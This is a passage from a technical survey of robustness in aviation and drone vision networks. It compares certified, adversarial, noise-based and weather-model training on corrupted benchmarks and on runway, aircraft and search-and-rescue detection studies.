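Sun and colleagues blame the Gaussian noise used in training, which in proportion changes a photograph's high frequencies much more than its low ones. Their remedy, FourierMix, creates extra training images as follows:

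1. Split a training image into its frequencies with the Fourier transform.
2. Multiply the strength of each frequency by a random factor close to 1, and shift each wave pattern by a random amount.
3. Turn the result back into an image and blend it with a geometrically distorted copy, such as a rotated one.
4. Blend several of these images with the original.

The changes are proportional to what the photograph already contains, so low frequencies vary as much as high ones. The "fog noise" experiment in *A Fourier Perspective* instead added random patches unrelated to the scene, which made accuracy in fog worse.

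FourierMix also uses a consistency penalty, which raises the training loss when the network gives different answers to altered copies of the same image. The penalty can also be used without FourierMix, so the two effects can be compared. The table gives average certified radii. For FourierMix, it gives the result with the better of two penalties on each dataset.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C, all | CIFAR-10-C, low frequency | ImageNet-C, all | ImageNet-C, low frequency |
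|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 0.301 | 0.256 | 0.155 |
| Gaussian noise and consistency penalty | 0.439 | 0.346 | 0.395 | 0.220 |
| FourierMix and consistency penalty | 0.460 | 0.384 | 0.399 | 0.242 |

Sun and colleagues report gains of 26.7% on CIFAR-10-C, 54.4% on CIFAR-100-C and 55.9% on ImageNet-C over plain noise training. Most of the gain comes from the consistency penalty. On ImageNet-C, the penalty alone raises the average radius by 0.139, and FourierMix adds only 0.004. FourierMix matters more for low-frequency corruptions, where it provides almost half of the gain on CIFAR-10-C and a quarter on ImageNet-C.

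On ImageNet-C, FourierMix improves the average radius in fog only slightly, from 0.013 to 0.041, against 0.751 on clean images. AugMix, an older method of distorting training images, also reaches 0.041 when combined with a consistency penalty. Adapting the network at test time by updating its normalization layers on 500 corrupted images slightly lowered the average radius on CIFAR-10-C, from 0.363 to 0.356. Sun and colleagues describe the gap between high and low frequencies as an open problem.

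Sun and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods can depend on the benchmark. AutoAugment, which selects image distortions automatically, beat plain noise training on CIFAR-10-C (0.372 against 0.363) but did worse on a second set of ten different corruptions (0.304 against 0.314). They attribute this mainly to the overlap between AutoAugment's distortions and those in CIFAR-10-C.

### Newer certified networks

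Research since 2022 has improved certificates on clean images. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a network with a known Lipschitz constant that classifies 81.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. It certifies 70.6% of all the images at an L2 radius of 36/255, and 42.5% at 108/255. *LipNeXt* (2026), which extends this approach to networks with billions of parameters, compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Scores on these standard test images do not measure how well the certificates hold in fog.

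*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared ordinary training, adversarial training and several kinds of certified training on corrupted versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Certified training prepares a network so that a verifier can prove its robustness to L∞ perturbations. Both adversarial and certified training did better than ordinary training on blur, noise and pixelation but worse on brightness and contrast changes. Mao and colleagues suggest that these global changes move the image outside the neighborhood that robust training protects.

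These results concern accuracy, not certified radii. The score is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones, which makes networks with low clean accuracy look better. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified networks trained at 8/255 exceeded 54.3% on clean images, compared with 91.3% for ordinary training. The ranking by certified accuracy was not closely related to the ranking on corrupted images, so a developer cannot choose a network for bad weather by comparing certificates.

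### Lipschitz-constrained runway detectors

In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) limit the Lipschitz constant of most of an object detector and test it partly on LARD, a set of runway images from flight simulators. They test it only against adversarial attacks, not fog, rain or any other corruption. The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for an L2 attack radius of 1. The attack results come from 1,000 randomly chosen test images.

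| Detector | Clean | Attack on classification | Attack on box position | Attack that hides objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| Lipschitz-constrained | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

The constraint barely lowers the detector's score on clean runway images and helps considerably under attack, though attacks still cut the score by between about half and four fifths. The attacks are also tiny compared with the changes weather makes to an image. An L2 radius of 1 spread evenly over a 1024-by-1024-pixel color image changes each value by about 0.14/255.

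Lébé and colleagues provide no certificates. They leave the part that predicts box coordinates unconstrained, because it is unclear how well Lipschitz-constrained networks can handle regression. They cite one earlier study of a Lipschitz-constrained detector, in which Becktor and colleagues (2020) tested Gaussian noise and blur on a two-class maritime dataset.

Such a detector's behavior in fog is therefore unknown. Fog may be a problem because a low Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores for two similar images can differ. As fog makes a faint runway look more like bare grass, the gap between their scores must eventually shrink. A developer could test whether this matters in practice by adding synthetic fog to the LARD images and comparing the two detectors.

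### What a certificate can support

Certificates are better suited to sensor noise than to weather. Smoothing certificates, as *Position* (2025) describes them, guarantee that a network's output does not change under additive perturbations, and sensor noise is roughly additive. If the noise in a camera image has an L2 norm below the certified radius, the certificate proves that the noise did not change the output.

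However, the noise must be very small. Random noise with standard deviation s across n color values has an L2 norm of about s√n. For a 224-by-224-pixel color image, a radius of 0.600 therefore allows a standard deviation of about 0.4/255. Rounding each value to one of 256 levels produces an error with a norm of about 0.44, so this radius covers little more than rounding error.

The votes used in smoothing also support a more useful claim about random noise. Suppose that at least 95% of the noisy copies of an image, made with σ = 0.5, get the answer "runway". The certified radius, which covers the worst possible perturbation, is 0.82. The same votes show that the network gives this answer at least 95% of the time in random noise with a norm of about 194, though this covers only Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. A safety case could cite both figures if it stated the noise level and showed that the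 camera's noise is similar. The camera's noise may not be similar at night, because photon noise varies with the brightness of each pixel.

Computing time limits the use of such certificates in flight. At 1,000 images per second, a network takes 100 seconds to classify 100,000 noisy copies of one image, and an aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers 7 km in that time. A developer could still certify recorded images on the ground. A network with a known Lipschitz constant needs only one pass to certify each image.

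The program that computes a certificate can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe work that found exploitable errors in a published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius. They also warn that a common way of calculating the Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and gives a radius that is too large. An assessor would need to check the certifier's code and arithmetic as well as the theorem behind it.

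## What has been tested on aircraft and drone vision?

Researchers have tested aircraft and drone vision against adversarial attacks and in simulated bad weather, but almost always in separate studies. I know of no published experiment in which researchers adversarially trained an aviation network and then tested it in fog, rain or darkness, though one may exist. For now, we can only infer the effect on a runway detector from results on photographs of everyday objects.

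*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* and the Lipschitz-constrained detector of Lébé and colleagues cover only adversarial attacks. Several other groups measured only natural degradation. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, added blur, noise and fog to runway images. Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *AVOIDDS*, varied the clouds and the time of day in images of other aircraft. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, simulated smoke, rain and darkness in search-and-rescue images from drones. He and colleagues corrupted overhead images. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* covers both attacks and weather, but its rankings compare network designs, not training methods.

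### Small and distant targets

In most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs the object fills much of the frame, but a runway is tiny in a landing camera's image at the start of the approach. The images in *LARD 2.0* are 1,024 pixels on each side, cover a 60-degree field of view and show runways from 280 m to 6 km away. At 6 km on a normal 3-degree descent, a runway 45 m wide and 3 km long is about 7 pixels wide at its near end and 16 pixels tall. At 280 m, the near end is about 140 pixels wide.

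The same error in a box's position lowers its IoU more when the target is small. If a detector draws a 7-by-16-pixel box one pixel too far to the left, the drawn box and the true box share 96 of their combined 128 pixels, an IoU of 0.75. An error of two pixels gives 0.56. On a box 140 pixels wide, the same two-pixel error leaves the IoU at 0.97. On clear daytime images, the baseline detector in *LARD 2.0* scores an mAP of 0.967 when a box needs an IoU of 0.5 to count as correct, but 0.812 when it needs 0.75.

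One-pixel errors also matter for the position estimate. If a landing system judged distance only from the runway's width, measuring a 7-pixel runway one pixel too wide would place the aircraft about 800 m too close. Real systems do better because a second network looks for the runway's corners in a crop around the box, and the solver uses all of them. But the corner network needs the runway's outline, whereas a classifier can recognize a dog even when its outline is blurred.

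Haze makes distant targets fainter as well as smaller. At a visibility of 5 km, the haze equation gives these shares of the runway's light reaching the camera:

| Distance to the runway | Width of its near end | Share of its light reaching the camera |
|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 7 pixels | 3% |
| 2 km | 20 pixels | 30% |
| 280 m | 140 pixels | 85% |

The standard fog corruption lays a haze pattern over the whole image regardless of distance, so a faraway runway loses no more contrast than the grass just below the aircraft. Vinaykumar and Kamasani cite earlier work in which corruptions that account for a scene's geometry exposed failures missed by filters applied uniformly across the image. A detector's score on standard fog may therefore overstate its performance at long range and understate it at short range.

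### An adversarially trained runway network

*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* first trains a large vision transformer to find lanes in 35,000 road images, then adapts it to runways with federated learning. Five parties, each with 2,800 LARD images of its own, train the network separately and share only their updates to it.

The researchers trained on each clean image paired with an attacked copy, using one type of normalization layer for the clean image and another for the attacked one. AdvProp separates the two in a similar way and almost avoided the fog loss on CIFAR-10, so this runway network might also lose little in fog.

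The network estimates the aircraft's distance along the approach, its vertical and lateral path angles, and its yaw, pitch and roll. The table shows the average error over these six values. The errors under attack are also averages over seven attack methods, including PGD and the fast gradient sign method.

| Test images | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, without the adversarial part of training |
|---|---|---|---|
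| 2,221 simulated | 19.5% | 21.4% | 43.9% |
| 103 from real landings | 26.3% | 29.0% | 48.5% |

Adversarial training roughly halved the error under attack on the simulated images. However, the same algorithms generated the attacks for training and testing, so the results do not show how the network would handle an unfamiliar attack. The paper does not report the attack radius. It also omits the error on clean images without adversarial training, so readers cannot tell whether the training made the network less accurate on those images, as it usually does.

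The attacks raised the error by 1.9 points on simulated images and 2.7 points on real ones. Switching from simulated to real images, with no attack, raised it by 6.8 points. So the network handles the attacks it trained on better than a natural change in image source. With only 103 real images, the size of that gap is uncertain, but the result agrees with the photograph experiments, where robustness to attacks seldom carried over to natural shifts.

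The researchers did not run a weather test. According to *LARD 2.0*, the original LARD dataset also includes hand-picked real "edge cases" that go beyond fair conditions. Running the finished network on those images would have been a small first test.

### Blur, noise and fog on runway images

Dario and colleagues trained YOLOv5-n, a small standard detector, on 6,410 simulated runway images from LARD, all in clear daylight. They tested it on 2,212 images of runways it had not seen, and then on copies with five of the standard corruptions at three strengths. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew any false box, and a box needed an IoU of at least 0.7 to be correct. The detector made errors on 20.2% of the undegraded images.

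| Corruption | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Brightness | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |
| Defocus blur | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

Of the five corruptions, fog harmed the runway detector least and noise harmed it most. Adversarially trained photo classifiers improved greatly on noise in CIFAR-10 but got much worse in fog. If a runway detector responded the same way, its average over the five corruptions could well improve even though it did worse in fog.

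That average would be a poor basis for choosing a detector. The noise and fog strengths again have no physical units, so the strong noise may be far worse than any daytime camera produces, while the strong fog may be milder than fog that closes an airport. The fog is also applied equally at every distance, so the results probably overstate how well the detector works on long approaches.

Adding an adversarially trained copy of the same detector to this test would answer much of the question. Dario and colleagues have published their code, the network is small, and they trained it for only 20 passes through the data.

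They also tested a monitor that screens images before they reach the detector. It measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is unusual compared with the training images. In strong fog, the detector got 293 of every 1,000 images wrong. The monitor rejected 281 of those, but also 666 of the 707 that the detector got right. Of the 53 images left, 12 were wrong, an error rate of about 23%, compared with 29% without the monitor. The monitor made the system safer in fog mainly by rejecting almost every image, and the few it accepted were only slightly more reliable than foggy images in general.

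*LARD 2.0* contains about 110,000 images of runways at major airports, rendered by five map services and flight simulators. It covers only fair weather because some of the five sources cannot render night or bad weather, and it leaves both to future work. A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane flight simulator did well on X-Plane images but poorly on those from the other sources. If a developer trained a detector on satellite imagery and tested it in simulated rain, part of any loss in performance would therefore come from the simulator's style and not from the rain. Comparing wet and dry images from the same simulator would isolate the effect of the rain.

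### Other aircraft in cloud

A detect-and-avoid system detects nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. Smyers and colleagues rendered 72,000 images of encounters between aircraft in X-Plane, with six kinds of cloud cover, three types of aircraft, four regions and times from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. The images do not cover night, and the cloud categories do not include rain or fog.

The researchers trained one YOLOv8 detector on the full range of conditions and another only on images taken in one region before 3 p.m. with little cloud. They then tested both in 8,640 simulated encounters that would end in a near mid-air collision unless the system acted. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

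| Condition | mAP, trained on all conditions | mAP, trained on fair conditions | Near collisions, all conditions | Near collisions, fair conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.866 | 0.764 | 14.3% | 16.5% |
| Clear | 0.856 | 0.687 | 15.8% | 18.8% |
| Overcast | 0.882 | 0.747 | 13.8% | 16.3% |
| Stratus | 0.783 | 0.684 | 14.2% | 17.4% |
| Late afternoon | 0.846 | 0.657 | 14.9% | 18.1% |

Among the cloud types, the first detector scored lowest in stratus, a low, even layer of cloud, but near collisions in stratus were no more common than average. Smyers and colleagues found that detection scores and collision rates were correlated overall but could diverge in particular conditions. One possible reason is that the system sees the other aircraft in many frames and may need to detect it in only some of them. With 1,440 encounters per cloud type, chance moves each collision rate by about a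 percentage point, so most differences between clouds are too small to interpret.

Both detectors did worse under clear skies than under overcast ones. Smyers and colleagues suggest that the other aircraft blends into the terrain in clear air or stands out better against pale cloud. Worse weather therefore doesn't always make detection harder, and the background matters as much as the air between the camera and the aircraft.

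The first detector beats the second in every row, but this is weak evidence that training in varied weather helps, because the second was also trained on about a tenth as many images, all from one region. Distance affected detection more than any cloud type did. The first detector's mAP was 0.979 for aircraft within 150 m, 0.942 between 150 and 500 m, and 0.714 beyond that. Two aircraft flying toward each other, each at 65 m/s, close 500 m in under four seconds, so the long-range score matters most for detecting an aircraft in time to turn.

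### People seen from drones

Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran three detectors of very different design on two sets of search-and-rescue images. HERIDAL shows wilderness from high up in frames of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, and SARD shows staged rescues from lower down in frames of 640 by 640. The researchers chose each detector's confidence threshold on clean images and kept it fixed, as an operator in the field would have to. The work is a preprint by two authors at a high school, who have released the code and all the results.

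The table gives recall, the share of people found, for the YOLOv11 detector at the highest of three severities.

| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.9% | 89.1% |
| Sun glint on water | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| Smoke | 40.7% | 39.1% |
| Dust | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| Rain | 5.6% | 85.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.3% | 47.8% |
| Low light | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Unlike the standard fog levels, the smoke levels can be converted into physical terms. The strongest smoke lets about a quarter of the light through, as would a visibility of about 4.3 km when viewing a runway 2 km away. That is far from dense fog, but it made the detector miss half of the people it had found in clean SARD images.

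Dust and smoke reduce the picture's overall contrast by almost the same amount, but dust reduced detection performance much more. The two hazes also differ in color, patchiness and the grain that dust adds, and the experiment did not separate these effects. Loss of contrast alone therefore does not determine how much a detector's performance drops, so a single number such as visibility is a weaker basis for predicting how well a runway detector will work in haze.

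Rain and motion blur did mild damage in the SARD dataset and nearly total damage in HERIDAL. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled both effects to the size of the frame, so the strongest blur smeared each point over 16 pixels in SARD and 100 in HERIDAL. Most people were a similar size in pixels in both datasets, and in HERIDAL the blur was longer than most of them. A test of motion blur for landing would also need to state the runway's size in pixels, since a 16-pixel blur would erase a runway 7 pixels wide but hardly affect one 140 pixels wide.

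Sun glint was the mildest condition on HERIDAL, but it added false detections. On SARD, Faster R-CNN's precision fell from 96.7% to 51.3% as false detections rose from 33 to 655. For landing, a false runway may be more dangerous than a missed one, and a score based on recall would not count false runways.

All three detectors found nobody at the strongest low-light level, which keeps about 1/22 of the original light. Vinaykumar and Kamasani call this a dim dusk exposure, not darkness. To check the simulation, they ran the SARD-trained YOLOv11 on 300 real night images taken by drones over cities, and it found 2 of 759 people. Those images differ from SARD in scene and scale, and there was no daytime comparison, so darkness may not explain the whole failure.

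Retraining the detectors with some mildly darkened images raised YOLOv11's recall from zero to 18.8% at the strongest level of simulated darkness, a level not used in training. On the real night images, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 people instead of 2. The other two detectors also improved on simulated darkness, but RT-DETR, a transformer, lost an average of 4.3 points on the other conditions. So even training aimed at one condition can improve results on simulated images and barely help on real ones. It would be surprising if adversarial training, which doesn't target darkness, did better.

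When the detectors failed, they usually missed a person entirely rather than drawing the box in the wrong place. When YOLOv11 still found a person in a degraded SARD image, its box overlapped the clean-image box with an average IoU between 0.78 and 0.98. An operator who sees no boxes in a frame cannot tell whether nobody is there or the detector has stopped working. The photograph benchmarks don't show this kind of failure because they test classifiers, which always give some answer. A landing crew, unlike a search team, knows that there should be a runway ahead and can treat a missing detection as a fault.

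### Do rankings under attack and in weather agree?

Mei, Lian and colleagues (2024) ranked detectors on DOTA's overhead images, first clean, then with weather and noise, then under four patch attacks. A patch attack changes one region of the picture by any amount, as a printed sign on or beside an aircraft on the ground would. Adversarial training does not usually include such attacks. The preprint of *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* lists the best networks for each test.

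| Test | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | Swin Transformer |
| Fog, rain and snow (same order in each) | YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | Swin Transformer |
| Patch attack of Thys and colleagues | Swin Transformer | YOLOv5 | Cascade R-CNN |
| APPA attack, patch on the target | Cascade R-CNN | FreeAnchor | YOLOv5 |
| APPA attack, patch beside the target | Faster R-CNN | FreeAnchor | Cascade R-CNN |
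| CBA attack | VFNet | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |

The detectors rank in the same order in bad weather as on clean images. Under attack, their order is different and changes from one attack to the next. YOLOv5, for example, is the best detector in all three kinds of weather but is not in the top five when the adversarial patch is beside the target.

Among image classifiers tested on overhead scenes, Swin-T was the most accurate in fog, rain and snow, but it was not among the five most accurate under a ten-step PGD attack. Only MobileNetV3-L was in the top five both in fog and under PGD. AutoAttack reduced every classifier's accuracy to below 0.05%.

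That last result limits what the attack rankings can show. When a strong attack defeats every network, their order may depend on small differences that have little to do with robustness. The rankings also leave out how far apart the networks are. They are good evidence that a developer cannot pick a detector for bad weather by its rank under attack, but they provide little evidence about whether training against attacks would change performance in weather.

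### Proofs about noise, brightness and contrast

Formal verification uses a proof that covers every change within a stated range, instead of a set of test images. According to *LARD 2.0*, Kouvaros and colleagues applied it in 2023 to the keypoint networks that locate an aircraft relative to the runway. The value of such a proof in bad weather depends on the range of changes it covers.

Noise can move each color value separately, so a proof about noise in a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image has to cover about 3.1 million unknowns. Brightness and contrast need only one each. If x is an image, m its average value, b a shift in brightness and c the share of contrast that remains, the changed images are

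$$x_{\text{bright}} = x + b, \qquad x_{\text{contrast}} = m + c\,(x - m)$$

A proof for all noise up to a radius ε also covers any brightness shift up to ε, because the noise could produce that shift. It covers very little loss of contrast, though. Multiplying contrast by c moves a value that lies 0.4 from the average by 0.4 × (1 − c), so a radius of 4/255 allows a loss of only about 4%. A proof in which only c varies could cover a much larger loss because it has to check only the images along one line.

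With only one unknown, the result can still be poor, as the weak brightness guarantee for the toy detector in *VerifIoU* showed, but the question is closer to the one a pilot would ask. If haze were equally thick across the picture, the haze equation would be exactly a reduction in contrast to c = t plus a shift in brightness. Real haze thickens with distance, so t differs from pixel to pixel.

On a landing approach, most of those distances can be calculated from the aircraft's height and attitude, because the ground around a runway is nearly flat. The remaining unknowns are the density and brightness of the haze. We could express the limit of a proof over those two as a visibility in kilometers, if the verifier could handle the way the haze's effect varies across the image.

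## Can one network be made robust to attacks and to weather?

Several training methods raise accuracy on corrupted photographs by about ten points with almost no loss on clean ones, but they add little robustness to attacks. Most of them also barely change accuracy in fog. Training on simulated fog raises accuracy in that kind of fog but lowers it somewhat in clear air. Researchers have seldom tested the same network against both attacks and weather, so there is little evidence that one network can withstand both.

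### Training on noise

The simplest method adds Gaussian noise to the training images. Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further with noise on half of the images in each batch. The strength of the noise mattered a lot, and a standard deviation of about 0.5, half of the pixel range, worked best. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%.

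About three fifths of that gain comes from the three noise corruptions, one of which is the same Gaussian noise used in training. On the other twelve corruptions, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, mostly because of better results on blur, pixelation and JPEG images. In fog, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%.

Leaving half of the images clean is important. Kireev and colleagues explain that Gaussian noise vectors of a given strength all have nearly the same length, so a network trained only on noisy images learns to handle that length and does worse on weaker noise. On ImageNet-100, adding noise to every image lowered corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 46.7%, while adding it to half of them raised it to 55.2%. Training with half the images noisy also lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points, much more than in the ResNet-50 experiment, possibly because Kireev and colleagues trained from scratch instead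 of starting from a finished network.

Adversarial noise training replaces the fixed noise with the most harmful noise that a second, small network can find. This generator turns random numbers into noise, and the two networks train in alternation:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\big],\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon$$

Here φ stands for the generator's weights and p_φ for the distribution of the noise it produces. The formula resembles ordinary adversarial training, but the attacker controls only the distribution from which every pixel's noise is drawn, so it cannot fit a pattern to the image. However, the noise can be much larger. Rusak and colleagues set ε to 135, over twenty times the L2 norm that an L∞ radius of 4/255 allows on an image of the same size.

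Half of each batch again stays clean. The rest gets noise from the current generator and from saved earlier ones, so that the classifier does not forget how to handle their noise. This method scored 51.1% on ImageNet-C. In a second version, neighboring pixels get similar noise, which looks a little like snow. This version scored 50.4% overall, and 39% on snow compared with 36% for the first version. Both scored 44% in fog, slightly below the standard network.

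### Distorted and repainted training images

AugMix passes a training image through several random chains of distortions and blends the results. It takes its distortions from AutoAugment's list but leaves out five, including changes to contrast and brightness, because the benchmark tests those. Rusak and colleagues point out that some overlap remains, because one distortion AugMix keeps, which reduces the number of colors, looks much like JPEG compression.

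This rule makes the benchmark a fair test of unfamiliar degradations, but an aviation developer has no reason to follow it. A developer who expects haze should include contrast changes in training and then test the detector on real haze. AutoAugment's full list may therefore suit a landing system better than AugMix's shorter one, although the ImageNet-C score of a network trained with it would partly measure performance on corruptions similar to those seen in training.

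Stylized training images keep the shapes in a photograph but replace its textures using style transfer, which repaints a picture automatically. The idea comes from earlier work that found that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, and that relying more on shape makes them more accurate on corrupted images.

The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from Rusak and colleagues.

| Training | Clean | All corruptions | Without noise | Fog | Contrast | Snow |
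|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 46% | 39% | 33% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% | 44% | 39% | 35% |
| Adversarial noise, correlated | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Stylized images | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 47% | 43% | 41% |
| Adversarial noise and stylized images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% | 55% | 49% | 48% |

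AugMix is the only method in the table that improves clean accuracy. It gains 12 points on the contrast corruption but only one in fog, although both corruptions reduce contrast. So low contrast alone does not explain why fog is hard for a standard network.

The last row is the most encouraging for weather. Noise training and stylization each change accuracy in fog by two points or less, but together they raise it by nine. Gaussian noise with stylization did even better in fog, at 57%, while the first version of adversarial noise with stylization reached only 49%. Rusak and colleagues do not explain these differences, so it is unclear how dependable the gain is. The network in the last row is also two points less accurate than the standard network on clean images.

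### Adversarial training with a perceptual distance

Kireev and colleagues tried to make adversarial training itself more useful against corruptions by changing how it measures the size of a perturbation. An L2 norm treats a slight shift of the whole picture as a large change, though a person would hardly notice it. The learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) instead compares how a neural network responds to two images:

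$$d(x,x')^2=\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

Here φ_l(x) is the list of signals in layer l of the network for image x, and α_l is the weight given to that layer. On CIFAR-10-C, this distance follows a standard network's error rate across severities more closely than the L2 norm does for every group of corruptions except noise.

Searching for the worst image within a given LPIPS distance is slow, because each step has to bring the image back within the limit and the limit itself depends on a neural network. Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), avoids the search as follows:

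1. Pass the clean image through the network.
2. Compute how a change to the signals in each chosen layer would affect the loss.
3. Add a perturbation of limited L2 norm directly to the signals in each of those layers, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed signals.

The third step is the relaxation, because it allows perturbed signals that possibly no real image would produce. Training with this method on ImageNet-100 took 6.2 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5.8 hours for ordinary adversarial training and 3.9 hours for standard training.

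RLAT on its own is barely better than ordinary L2 adversarial training on ImageNet-100, with 48.8% corruption accuracy against 48.4%. It is more useful as an addition to other methods:

| ImageNet-100 training | Clean | Corrupted | Clean, with RLAT | Corrupted, with RLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6% | 47.5% | 86.5% | 48.8% |
| AugMix | 86.7% | 52.3% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| AugMix and consistency penalty | 88.4% | 59.3% | 87.1% | 61.1% |
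| Stylized images | 86.6% | 53.7% | 86.5% | 54.3% |
| Adversarial noise, correlated | 85.9% | 57.7% | 85.3% | 58.3% |

RLAT raised corruption accuracy by 0.6 to 2.5 points in all five comparisons. The consistency penalty, similar to the one used with FourierMix, added seven points to AugMix, so it is probably the better choice for a developer with time for only one addition.

The gains from RLAT are small enough that luck could account for some of them. Kireev and colleagues repeated RLAT training three times on CIFAR-10 and found a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If larger images behave similarly, the 2.5-point gain with AugMix is too large to be luck, while the 0.6-point gains are probably real but less certain. These gains are also averages, so they don't show the problem with fog. On CIFAR-10-C, training with Gaussian noise and gradient regularization, which penalizes a network whose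 loss is sensitive to its input, both lowered accuracy on fog and contrast, as adversarial training did.

### How much protection against attacks comes with it?

Rusak and colleagues attacked their noise-trained networks with PGD for the L∞ norm and another gradient-based attack for the L2 norm. The next table shows the results alongside the scores on corruptions.

| ResNet-50 training | All corruptions | Fog | Under L2 attack, radius 0.12 | Under L∞ attack, radius 0.001 |
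|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2% | 46% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 44% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial noise, uncorrelated | 51.1% | 44% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 29.1% | 6% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Noise training adds eight to ten points of accuracy under attack, so the two kinds of robustness do not conflict here. But the attacks are tiny. Their L∞ radius is 0.001, about a sixteenth of the usual 4/255, and they still cut the noise-trained networks' accuracy from about 75% to 28%. At the usual radius the networks would probably get almost nothing right. Rusak and colleagues meant the test only to check that noise training had not made the network easier to attack, and it is not evidence that noise training works as a defense.

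Adversarial noise training made the network much more robust to random noise, but it helped much less against an attacker who chooses each pixel. For noise produced by a newly trained generator, the median L2 size needed to fool the network rose from 15.7 for the standard network to 95.4. Against the attacker who chooses each pixel, with an L2 budget of 0.12, the same training raised accuracy by only nine points.

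Kireev and colleagues found that networks trained with RLAT were substantially more robust to L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 than networks given standard training, although they chose the RLAT radius to suit corruptions rather than attacks. They did not report attacks on networks trained with RLAT combined with AugMix, stylized images or adversarial noise, which are the networks a developer would most want to use.

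### Training against the worst weather instead of the worst pixels

Norm-bounded training prepares a network for changes that weather does not make. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, propose to keep the worst-case search but to confine it to changes that nature does make. They call a function that produces such changes a model of natural variation. If G is that function, the objective becomes

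$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(\theta,\,G(x,\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

The variable δ now holds the weather settings instead of a change for every pixel, and Δ is the range of settings that the network must handle. If G(x, δ) is x + δ and Δ is a norm ball, the formula is ordinary adversarial training again.

For haze, G could be the haze equation, and δ could hold two numbers, the density of the haze and its brightness. Training would then work as follows for each image:

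1. Try several combinations of density and brightness within the range.
2. Keep the hazy image on which the network's loss is highest.
3. Update the weights to reduce the loss on that image.

Because there are only two unknowns instead of millions, trying a few settings comes close to finding the true worst case. The range can also be stated in terms a pilot would understand, such as visibility down to 2 km.

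No known equation for snow or dusk is as simple as the one for haze, so Robey and colleagues also learn the model of variation from data. The model is like a network that turns clear images into snowy ones, with extra inputs that control how the snow looks. They then search over those inputs for the worst case.

Their experiments cover haze, snow, loss of color, and changes in lighting, contrast and background color. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes the work as a chapter, reports that the model-based networks significantly outperformed networks trained with standard or norm-bounded methods. The test images were handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, so the experiments support the principle but provide little evidence about a small, distant runway.

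The method depends on an accurate model of how the data varies, and *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* makes this a condition for other uses. Training on a poor imitation of weather can do harm, as the fog noise did on CIFAR-10. A worst-case search could increase that harm, because it looks for the settings where the network performs worst, and the simulation may be least realistic at some of them.

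Model-based training also gives no reason to expect robustness to attacks. A network that finds the runway at every haze density can still fail when an attacker changes pixels in ways that haze does not. To make a network robust to both haze and attacks, a developer would have to include both kinds of change in the inner search, for example by adding a small norm-bounded perturbation to the worst hazy image.

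### Fog training for a drone detector

The most detailed test of fog training in an aviation setting uses a ground camera to detect drones. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, trained one YOLOv5m detector on clear video frames and another on an equal mixture of clear and artificially foggy frames. They trained each version three times and tested all of them on separate videos with ten levels of fog. The scores are mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

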